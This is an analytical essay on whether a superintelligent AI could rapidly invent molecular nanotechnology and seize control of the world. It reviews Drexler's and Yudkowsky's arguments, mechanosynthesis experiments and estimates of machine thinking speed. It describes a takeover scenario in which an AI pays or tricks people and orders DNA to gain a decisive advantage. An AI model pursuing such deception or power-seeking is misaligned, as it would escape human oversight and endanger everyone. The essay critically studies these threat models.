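# Could a machine develop nanotechnology faster than humans, and would humans still control the world?

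## The argument and its terms

Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical form of manufacturing in which machines about the size of large molecules would build things by putting atoms or molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Living cells do something similar when they string amino acids together into proteins, but these machines would have a much wider choice of materials. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can. Since the 1980s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a computer system far more capable than any person, which is also hypothetical, would invent these machines very quickly, and that whoever controlled the machines would control the world.

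The whole argument seldom appears in one place. Its parts, in order, are these:

1. Advanced nanotechnology is physically possible.
2. A machine could think much faster than people do.
3. Most of the work of inventing advanced nanotechnology is thinking.
4. The rest of the work, which means experiments and construction, can go quickly.
5. AI would reach the necessary ability suddenly, before others could catch up or respond.
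6. The first holder of the technology could overpower everyone else.
7. Humans would then lose control of the world, or ought to give it up.

Steps 1 to 6 are claims of fact. Nobody can settle all of them today, but calculations, measurements and the record of past technologies bear on each one. Step 7 combines a prediction that humans would lose control, which events could prove wrong, with a value judgement that they ought to give it up. Neither a machine's speed nor its ability to take control would establish that judgement.

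Even the prediction requires a motive, which the first six steps don't supply. Step 6 is only that the holder *could* overpower everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the argument's best-known advocate, calls the inference from what a machine can do to what it will do the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". The term appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The motive could also be a human's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate dangers.

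Yudkowsky also warns, in the same chapter, that every added detail makes a whole story less probable, even though many listeners find the detailed version more likely. The argument here has seven steps, which is a lot of detail, but the steps play different roles. Steps 2, 3 and 4 serve the same purpose, which is to shorten the research. If step 1 fails, the nanotechnology argument fails, but the general worry about AI taking power remains, since a very capable machine might find some other route.

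### Nanotechnology, superintelligence, takeoff

Most of what people now call nanotechnology has little to do with step 1. In everyday use, the word covers almost any work with structures between about one and a hundred nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Typical products are nanomaterials, such as the mineral particles in some sunscreens or the carbon nanotubes that stiffen some plastics. Factories make these in bulk by controlling the temperature, pressure and ingredients, and chemistry determines where the atoms end up.

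In this argument, advanced nanotechnology means machinery that builds products by controlling the placement of molecules or atoms. It is also called atomically precise manufacturing, which Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, define as the assembly of materials with atomic precision. They add that it does not exist and may not be feasible. Mechanosynthesis means forming chemical bonds by mechanically holding and positioning the reacting parts. An assembler, a term from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, is a molecular machine that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself, by guiding chemical reactions.

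*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says ordinary chemistry is a little like shaking bags of Lego bricks until some of them stick. Mechanosynthesis would be like picking up single bricks and putting each one where you want it. Because of this difference, growth or decline in the nanomaterials trade is not evidence for or against step 1.

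Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The word covers two ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "weak superintelligence" for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster. He thought that a strong superintelligence would differ in kind, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Step 2 requires only speed. Confident versions of steps 3 and 4 usually assume better thinking as well, because thinking a million times faster would not make a mediocre chemist a better one, and the hope is that a better chemist would need fewer experiments.

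*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) gives another reason to distrust the usual picture. Drexler argues that the standard definitions blur two kinds of intelligence, the ability to learn, which a child has, and the ability to perform, which a senior expert has. He also separates superintelligence from agency, which means pursuing goals by planning and acting in the world. A program that used knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to translate books better than any human would be superintelligent at its task, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another. He expects AI to arrive as a growing set of such services, including one that develops new services, and he would focus more on the people who use them than on a single machine with plans of its own. If he is right, the "first holder" in step 6 is more likely to be a government or a company than a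 machine.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "hard takeoff", a phrase that appears in the book-length debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, is an abrupt one. Step 5 is the claim that takeoff will be fast. This is separate from the claim that nanotechnology research will be fast, since AI could take twenty years to reach superhuman ability and then solve molecular engineering in a month, or become superhuman overnight and then need twenty years in the laboratory.

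### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

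Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he was not warning against building one. He also thought one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993.

Drexler brought nanotechnology into the argument. A few pages of his *Engines of Creation* (1986) contain most of steps 2 to 6. He estimated that brainlike hardware could run about a million times faster than a brain. He argued that engineers do so many experiments because they can't predict exactly how bulk materials will behave, such as how a new alloy will respond to ten million bends. Designers working with exact molecular parts would mostly calculate, and would experiment where that was quicker or cheaper or, more rarely, where basic knowledge was lacking. He expected many fields of technology to reach the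 limits set by natural law in a short time and advance no further. He also warned that AI systems with great technical ability could upset the world's military balance by giving one side "a sudden, massive lead".

In Drexler's version, though, assemblers build both the million-fold machine and the equipment for its rapid experiments. AI and nanotechnology advance each other. The largest figures therefore describe how fast technology would move once assemblers exist, and they give much weaker support to the idea that a machine without assemblers could quickly invent them. Drexler also expected automated engineering to hasten the first assembler, but in 1986 he considered assemblers a safer forecast than AI. He thought protein design gave engineers solid grounds for confidence, whereas genuine AI would need new science. Three decades later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, he remarked that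 one used to be able to talk about nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that it was now the other way around.

In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, AI comes before nanotechnology. The AI starts without assemblers, but it has an internet connection, people it has paid or tricked into helping, and access to commercial laboratories that make DNA to order. With these it develops nanotechnology in about a week, by way of designed proteins. Yudkowsky offered this as one imaginable path and said that he did not know the shortest one. Nanotechnology matters in this scenario because it would let an AI that thinks fast also act fast in the physical world. Events would then move at the AI's pace, and a narrow lead might be decisive. In one of his examples, the winning AI reaches nanotechnology six hours before its rival.

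The chapter also gives a reason for step 5, using an analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. The pile grew steadily, but its behaviour changed abruptly once each fission set off, on average, at least one more, because the chain reaction could then sustain itself. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving software might have a similar threshold, with a great difference between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements and one that triggers 1.0006. The analogy shows how a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect, but not whether AI research has such a threshold. Yudkowsky thought large jumps were probable, but another of his stated reasons for assuming them was caution, which is a reason to prepare for a jump rather than evidence that one will come.

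Other writers treated the two technologies as separate dangers. In an essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) put molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines among the gravest risks of the century, citing Drexler for the first and Yudkowsky for the second. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the case for worrying about AI to a much larger readership. It also gave step 6 its usual name, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to allow its holder to achieve complete world domination.

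Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest recent statement of the argument. Their book holds that if superhuman AI is built, humans will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They discuss nanotechnology in the online supplement, where they describe working out this kind of engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They don't expect testing to take all that long, and they say that the first to have the technology would gain a permanent and decisive advantage. They call the part about invention their best guess and say that the book doesn't depend on it. Its takeover story deliberately leaves out any general-purpose ability to build with atomic precision, because they believe a superintelligence would win without one. This hedge is reasonable, but it means that nanotechnology is no longer a premise of the argument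 and only illustrates how much room for invention remains.

Some reviewers were not persuaded, including Kraus (2025), whose review is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In his Guardian piece, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. The criticism is fair, and Good's forecast, made for the same argument, also missed its date. But Shariatmadari concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Missed dates are a reason to doubt a forecaster's timing, and each of the seven steps still has to be judged separately.

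The argument still circulates. On 18 September 2026, the German news agency dpa published an article, also carried by the Rhein-Zeitung, on whether AI could escape human control. It cites Yudkowsky's claim that a far superior intelligence could design tiny artificial life forms that multiply from simple raw materials and give it computing power beyond anyone's reach. The article adds that other experts dismiss such fears.

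### Days, years or decades

Suppose human scientists would need thirty years to develop advanced nanotechnology without superintelligent help. This figure is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true one. People who have thought about how long it would take with superintelligent help give three broad answers.

One is days to weeks. This is Yudkowsky's answer, and it requires thirty years to shrink by a factor of roughly a thousand.

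Another view is that decades of progress would fit into years. On this view, AI would do its thinking almost at once and then spend most of its time waiting for laboratories and factories, so thirty years of progress might take three, for example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this view and lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that such a period could bring, along with bioweapons and drone swarms.

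The third answer is that little outside software would speed up. A computer can write and test a program without physical experiments, so programs might improve very quickly while physical work continued at close to its usual pace. Nanotechnology would then take decades even with superintelligent help, if it came at all.

The answers differ over how far a machine could speed up or avoid laboratory work. Suppose thinking takes up nine-tenths of the thirty years, and a machine does it instantly. Three years of laboratory work remain. To finish in a week, that work must go about 150 times faster, or the machine must find a way to avoid nearly all of it. Faster thinking alone does not close that gap, so the argument depends heavily on step 4.

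The argument is about how far superintelligence would shorten the research, not about what molecular machines can do. Two chemists could agree that such machines are possible, on how they would work, and even on the thirty years, and still differ a thousandfold on how long a superintelligence would take. One expects noisy instruments, impure ingredients and experiments that need the product of the previous experiment to slow a machine about as much as they slow people. The other expects a good enough mind to find a way around most of these obstacles.

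## What advanced nanotechnology would be, and whether physics allows it

People who hope to manufacture things molecule by molecule have two kinds of machine in mind. One kind is soft, made of proteins, DNA or similar chain molecules, and works in water. Living cells are full of these machines. The ribosome, for instance, joins amino acids in the order set by a strand of genetic code, and the finished chain usually folds by itself into a working part. Engineers who take this route design new chains and let them fold.

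The other kind would be stiff, with parts made from small pieces of diamond or a similar solid in which strong bonds run in every direction, and it would work in a vacuum. Proponents call such materials "diamondoid". The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) points out in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that this causes confusion, because most chemists use the word only for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Stiff machines would make their products by mechanosynthesis, and the products could include more stiff machines.

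The soft route could lead to the stiff one. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Drexler proposed starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid. Engineers would use these to partly control where reactions happen, and use that control to build better machines. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario also starts from designed proteins. So nobody has to begin with diamond, but the more dramatic claims about strength and speed depend on somebody eventually building with it.

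### One mechanosynthesis step

The best worked example comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers attach two carbon atoms to a chosen spot on silicon.

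A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp metal needle just above a surface and maps the surface by measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap. Nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the needle, which is a problem if the needle is supposed to do chemistry. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by reversing the arrangement. The moving part is now a silicon chip with a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall, and the flat top of the pyramid is the building site. Molecules of known structure, scattered across another piece of silicon facing the pyramid, serve as both needles and tools.

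Each tool molecule has three legs, a rigid cage with a germanium atom at its top, and a pair of carbon atoms sticking up from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair so that it doesn't react too early. The procedure then goes like this:

1. Hydrogen covers the building site. Pulses of voltage knock off two hydrogen atoms and leave two silicon atoms with free bonds.
2. Away from the site, a higher voltage strips the iodine from the tool. The carbon pair is now a radical, meaning that it has an unpaired electron and reacts very readily.
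3. The researchers line up the tool with the two bare silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero. From here on, mechanical motion drives the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 50 picometres deeper each time (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre) and taking an image after each try. At some depth, the outer carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom.
5. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays behind, tips over and bonds to the other bare silicon atom.
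6. A fresh tool molecule images the site to check the result.

Pushing the tool closer can remove an energy barrier that heat would otherwise have to overcome. When Barrera and colleagues modeled pulling a hydrogen atom off silicon with the same kind of tool, they found a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts at one distance and none slightly closer in. Pulling the tool back is more delicate, because several bonds are under strain and the right one has to break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon–germanium bond was very slightly stronger than the carbon–silicon bond, but in practice the carbon–germanium bond usually broke. A calculation can do little to settle which of two outcomes will happen when they are this close.

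Stiffness matters because atoms never hold still. If a support behaves like a spring, heat makes the part it holds wobble around its resting place by a typical distance

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where T is the absolute temperature, k is the stiffness of the support and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre lets its part wobble by about 0.02 nanometres. That is small next to the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. A support a hundred times softer allows 0.2 nanometres, enough to bring the part to the wrong atom.

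Reducing stiffness increases the error rate much more than it increases the wobble. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the part strays more than 0.1 nanometres to either side. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this happens about once in a million tries, and at half that stiffness, about once in two thousand. These figures treat the wobble as movement along one line and ignore every other source of error. CBN's researchers kept the wobble down by cooling their equipment to about 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. A factory at room temperature would have to rely on stiffness instead, which is a good reason to prefer diamond to protein.

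Small error rates matter because a product may take many operations to build. If each operation succeeds 99 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a product that takes a thousand operations comes out right about once in twenty thousand attempts. A product that takes a million operations comes out right half the time only if the error rate is below one in a million.

The vacuum protects the radical. In ordinary air, gas molecules strike each atom of a surface hundreds of millions of times a second, so an uncapped tool would react with one of them long before it reached its target. At the pressure in CBN's equipment, less than a trillionth of an atmosphere, they strike each atom roughly once an hour.

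### Drexler's case, and the example of the cell

Drexler set out the physical case for stiff machines in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He used exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build with tools they don't yet have. He compares it to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik.

In Drexler's factories, conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most side reactions. Positioning would also speed up slow reactions, because two molecules in the best alignment vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, and every vibration is another chance to react. Drexler concluded that, with suitably chosen molecules, a device could do about a million operations a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

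Small machines also work fast because they move shorter distances. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many strokes in the same time. Larger devices would then join the parts these machines make into bigger ones, and the whole factory could fit on a desk.

The words "suitably chosen" are important because a factory that makes its own parts needs a reliable reaction for every kind of bond in those parts. Drexler's general argument gives a reason to think that some such reactions exist, but it can't show that there are enough of them.

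Biology is the other half of the case, and people often call it an existence proof. Bacteria and other cells prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, including copies of themselves, at room temperature and from simple ingredients. They do this with imperfect parts. A ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid about once in every few thousand, and the cell copes by destroying many faulty proteins and making more.

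Cells prove that soft machines can make biological sorts of things, but not that a machine can do similar work in a vacuum, with stiff parts, or with materials that no organism makes. No cell builds a jet engine or a microchip. Soft machines could be dangerous if misused, but they are a long way from a desktop factory.

### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that nanometre-scale robots would "never" arrive.

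Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled them all would need many fingers, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger wouldn't necessarily come off. He said that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later quoted that phrase in defending Drexler.

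Drexler answered that none of his designs had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to position the molecule as a whole. Smalley replied that a bigger building block would need even more fingers because it has more atoms to control. Drexler's argument is stronger, because CBN's tool holds a pair of carbon atoms by a single bond to one of them, and nothing has to hold the other.

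Stickiness is a more serious problem. A tool has to hold its cargo with a chemical bond, and that bond has to break when the tool delivers the cargo. titotal compares this to laying bricks with your hand glued to each brick. Theorists in the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. With germanium in the tip it failed four times out of five, and with silicon it failed every time. Simulation alone could not settle whether the tool would work, since a later, more detailed simulation had the germanium version succeeding every time, a result titotal found hard to believe.

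Drexler had mentioned enzymes and ribosomes as examples of machinery that does chemistry without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. A machine that used enzymes could make little beyond the materials found in living things, he argued, and a machine without them would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other means. In a letter of June 2004, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, since biochemists had shown in the 1980s that some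 work in organic solvents with hardly any water.

Smalley also asked how a machine would detect and repair its own faults. Drexler answered that engineers handle faults in ordinary factories with spare capacity and designs that tolerate failure. This is sensible, but it only outlines a solution, and nobody can check it without an actual machine.

Smalley made his best argument in his final letter. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together they will react, he wrote, but usually not in the way you want. All their atoms move as they react, and an arm that can move in only a few directions doesn't control the path they take. Drexler had already said that when one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer must choose other conditions or another product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of choices would work.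 The exchange ended without a reply from Drexler. It could hardly have gone further, because chemists have to find out by trying how long that list is.

### Heat, sticky surfaces and the 2006 review

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in *Soft Machines* (2004). He argued that Drexler's designs carry over habits from large-scale engineering that don't suit the nanoscale. In water, heat makes molecules constantly jostle every small part, an effect called Brownian motion. Surfaces also attract each other strongly for their size, so parts that touch tend to stick. Cells use both effects. Jostling brings molecules together, stickiness holds the right ones in place, and the two together make proteins fold. A machine of rigid gears and bearings has to overcome these effects, so Jones expected soft designs to work better.

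The reply is that a stiff machine would operate in a sealed vacuum rather than in water, so no liquid would jostle it. The formula above gives the stiffness needed to hold the remaining wobble to a given size. Judging by the formula alone, I think this is a fair answer for the inside of a factory.

It does not help a machine that has to work outside the factory, in blood or soil, where Jones's objection still fully applies.

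Whether designed machines could outperform cells depends partly on where they would work. Evolution can only modify what already survives, so it has never produced a vacuum chamber or a diamond bearing, and engineers have outperformed living things before by using materials that organisms lack. But cells have adapted to warm water over billions of years. A stiff machine might be far better than a cell at making hard, precise objects in a clean chamber and still be worse than a bacterium at living in a pond.

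In his 2003 letters, Drexler asked twice for an independent scientific review. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published one in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, a report that Congress had requested. The committee neither endorsed molecular manufacturing nor called it impossible. It found that theorists could do the calculations, but that nobody could reliably predict the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to laboratory work. This was a reasonable verdict at the time, and experiments since then have started to measure two of the unknowns, the reactions and the error rates.

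### What laboratories have built

Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported in 1990 that they had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag xenon atoms across a cold nickel surface and spell "IBM" with 35 of them. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so they moved the atoms into place without using chemical reactions.

Later experiments moved strongly bonded atoms. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between tip and surface, against a chosen atom in a cold silicon surface and pulled the atom out. They also put a single atom into a gap like the one this left. They did both with mechanical force alone, without applying a voltage. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped tin and silicon atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature to write the chemical symbol "Si". Both experiments count as simple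 mechanosynthesis, though they only rearranged atoms in a flat layer and did not build upward from it.

Hydrogen lithography is closer to practical use. Current from a microscope knocks chosen hydrogen atoms off a coated silicon surface, and a gas then reacts with the bare spots. Barrera and colleagues say the results include single-atom transistors and components for quantum computers. However, the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and so far the method can precisely place only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

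DNA origami belongs to the soft route. Researchers mix a DNA strand about 7,000 units long with short strands that pull it into a planned shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that people have made boxes, gears and rotors this way, and that one small batch yields about a trillion copies. A typical flat piece has around 200 attachment points spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are therefore six or seven nanometres apart, nearly thirty times the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon, so DNA origami positions things far more coarsely than mechanosynthesis does.

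Experiments with diamond have been disappointing. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to assemble molecular structures with many tools in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Diamond is hard to prepare, and it ruins the microscope tip. The team switched to silicon and did much better. In 2023 titotal described the field as fairly dead, but said a new technique might revive it.

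Two years later CBN published its inverted microscope. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the papers, so the old programme has in a sense resumed, on silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, added experiments on silicon without the hydrogen coating. CBN's success counts so far are these:

| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
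| Remove one hydrogen atom | Coated silicon | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Coated silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Coated silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Coated silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | Coated silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
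| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

The same tool placed its carbon pair 54 percent of the time on bare silicon, where it often tore out a silicon atom instead, and 93 percent of the time on coated silicon with two prepared gaps. Blue and colleagues then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, to strengthen the bond that had been breaking, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon every time. So far, Drexler's advice to change the conditions has worked. Smalley's list of reliable reactions is still short, but chemists can deliberately add to it.

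*Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary from a cryonics publication, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems, at least in these limited systems. Cryonics preserves dead people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, so its supporters have a stake in molecular repair. The conclusion still seems right if the measurements hold up. All three papers are preprints from a company that has filed patents on the work, and Blue and colleagues keep the underlying data private as the company's intellectual property. The commentary lists independent replication as still to come.

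Even a hundred successes in a hundred tries are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and a factory would need a rate thousands of times lower. Based on their separate success rates, the four carbon operations in Cowie and colleagues' sequence would all succeed in about 70 percent of runs.

Working at low temperatures also avoids some of the difficulty. The formula for wobble gives only about twice as much at room temperature as at 77 kelvin, so the silicon results at 77 kelvin are encouraging. But many unwanted reactions are far more common at higher temperatures, and these experiments don't test how the tools would behave at room temperature.

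### The distance to an assembler

CBN's largest carbon pattern is an X made of 18 atoms, and its longest continuous carbon structure is a chain of four. A cube of diamond a tenth of a micrometre wide, smaller than most bacteria, contains about 180 million atoms.

These experiments fall short of an assembler in more than size. Each tool molecule is spent after delivering one carbon pair, so building the X used up nine, and an assembler would need a way to reload its tools. The tools are made by ordinary bulk chemistry. The experiments transfer only hydrogen, carbon and silicon, and the products stay within a few atoms of the surface. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier operation, which is a start on error correction, but an assembler would have to find and fix its mistakes without a laboratory around it. Shvydun and colleagues call scaling up a huge barrier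 for the whole field, because every additional part is another thing that can fail.

The soft route has different gaps. DNA machines already move, and chemists can make them by the trillion, but they are floppy and can't yet do the chemistry needed to build a stiff part. Nobody has used a soft machine to carry out mechanosynthesis, which would join the two routes.

No known law of physics forbids an assembler, and at least one laboratory can now perform single operations of the kind it would need. Nobody has shown that enough of these operations can be combined, at a low enough error rate, to build a machine. A convincing sign that this is possible would be a part made by mechanosynthesis that then performed mechanosynthesis itself.

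## How much faster a machine could think

A machine would have to think very quickly to invent assemblers in a week, and advocates of the argument often say it would think a million times as fast as a person. Drexler worked out this number in a few paragraphs of *Engines of Creation*.

### Drexler's million

Drexler compared the parts of a brain with electronic parts. A synapse, where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, takes about a thousandth of a second to respond. Experimental electronic switches in the 1980s responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than a hundred metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of light. Signal speed would therefore limit how fast an electronic brain could think, so Drexler used the smaller ratio, a million.

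Drexler also thought that an electronic equivalent of the human brain would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain fills about 1,300, so signals in the smaller version would travel roughly a tenth as far, and it could run ten million times faster than a brain. Heat would probably prevent this, so he went back to a conservative figure of a million times faster. He assumed that the device would also give off a million times as much heat as a brain, which he put at 15 megawatts. He pictured it as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with three tons of cooling water flowing through it every minute.

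This device would do as much design work every ten seconds as an engineer does in a year. The arithmetic is right, since eight hours a day for 365 days is 2,920 hours, or about 10.5 million seconds, and a millionth of that is 10.5 seconds. The cooling figures are also consistent. Fifteen megawatts would heat that much water by 70 to 80 degrees Celsius, and Drexler describes the water as boiling hot when it leaves the block.

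But assemblers would build the block, and more of them would sit beside each artificial synapse to rewire it as the device learns. The estimate of thinking speed therefore doesn't apply to any machine built before the first assembler.

Ordinary chips already use electronic signals, and nobody needed assemblers to make them. But the speed of thought also depends on how many steps a thought takes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At 100 tokens a second, each token takes ten milliseconds, or 15 million clock cycles on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz. It takes that many because each token has to pass through dozens of layers of calculation in order, and because the chip has to keep fetching the model's billions of parameters from memory. Drexler called direct comparison between brains and the computers of his day almost useless. His estimate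 of a millionfold speedup applies to a machine with a brainlike structure, which today's AI systems don't have.

### What slows people down

The biological half of his comparison holds up well. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while thin fibres without insulation carry them at only about one metre per second. A nerve cell needs a millisecond or so to recover after it fires, but most cells in the cortex fire only a few times a second or less, far below the rate that recovery time would allow. The brain makes up for this slowness by having about 86 billion nerve cells working at once.

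Other limits matter more to a working scientist. People can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at a time, and they sleep for a third of their lives. New researchers need about twenty years of education, and nobody can copy what they have learned into another person's brain.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people who memorise shuffled cards or solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses, by contrast, take in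 around a billion bits per second.

Their figure measures only how fast people choose among possible actions, which is a small part of what the brain computes. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that it leaves out unconscious work, such as controlling the muscles that keep a person upright. This is a good objection to using the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but it matters less when comparing scientists with machines, because scientists do much of their work deliberately.

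Typing speed, about 10 bits per second for a human, is a poor guide to how fast scientists think. By that measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, produces 400 bits per second, or forty times the human rate. But a mathematician may think for a week and write one line, which may be worth more than a year of typing. Language models also write out much of the reasoning that people do silently.

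### Speed, copies and quality

A machine could beat human researchers by doing each step faster, by running many copies at once, or by having better ideas. People often confuse these, especially the first two, and talk as if a million copies of a mind were the same as one mind running a million times faster.

A proof might take a thousand working days, with each day's work building on the previous day's result. One mind with a million times human serial speed would finish it in 29 seconds. A million minds at human speed would still need a thousand days, though they could try a million different approaches in that time, which helps greatly when nobody knows which one will work. Most research includes some work that must happen in order and some that can be done in parallel. Amdahl's law describes how the share that must happen in order limits the speedup from adding more copies.

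Once a company has trained one expert system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow on the same day, which gives copies an advantage over human colleagues. But the copies are likely to share blind spots, more so than people who had different teachers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work and that some of the most valuable research is hard to split up. They also doubt that even a huge number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

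Drexler also considered running many minds at once, citing the AI pioneer John McCarthy's point that if engineers can put one mind in a metal skull, they can put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could run each of them at ten thousand times human speed. If a mind running at human speed uses 15 watts, that takes 1.5 gigawatts. The same power could run a hundred minds at a million times human speed. The total amount of thinking would be the same, but each of the hundred could finish the thousand-day proof in 29 seconds, while each of the ten thousand would need 48 minutes.

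### Twenty million researchers

The real systems of 2026 get most of their advantage from copies. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how large a workforce one AI developer could run if its models could do research as well as human experts. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. For the amount of text in a day's research, they use a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

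10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or twenty million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range of two million to two hundred million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes that a system with expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost more, particularly if expert work takes longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI would also have to stop using these computers to serve its paying customers.

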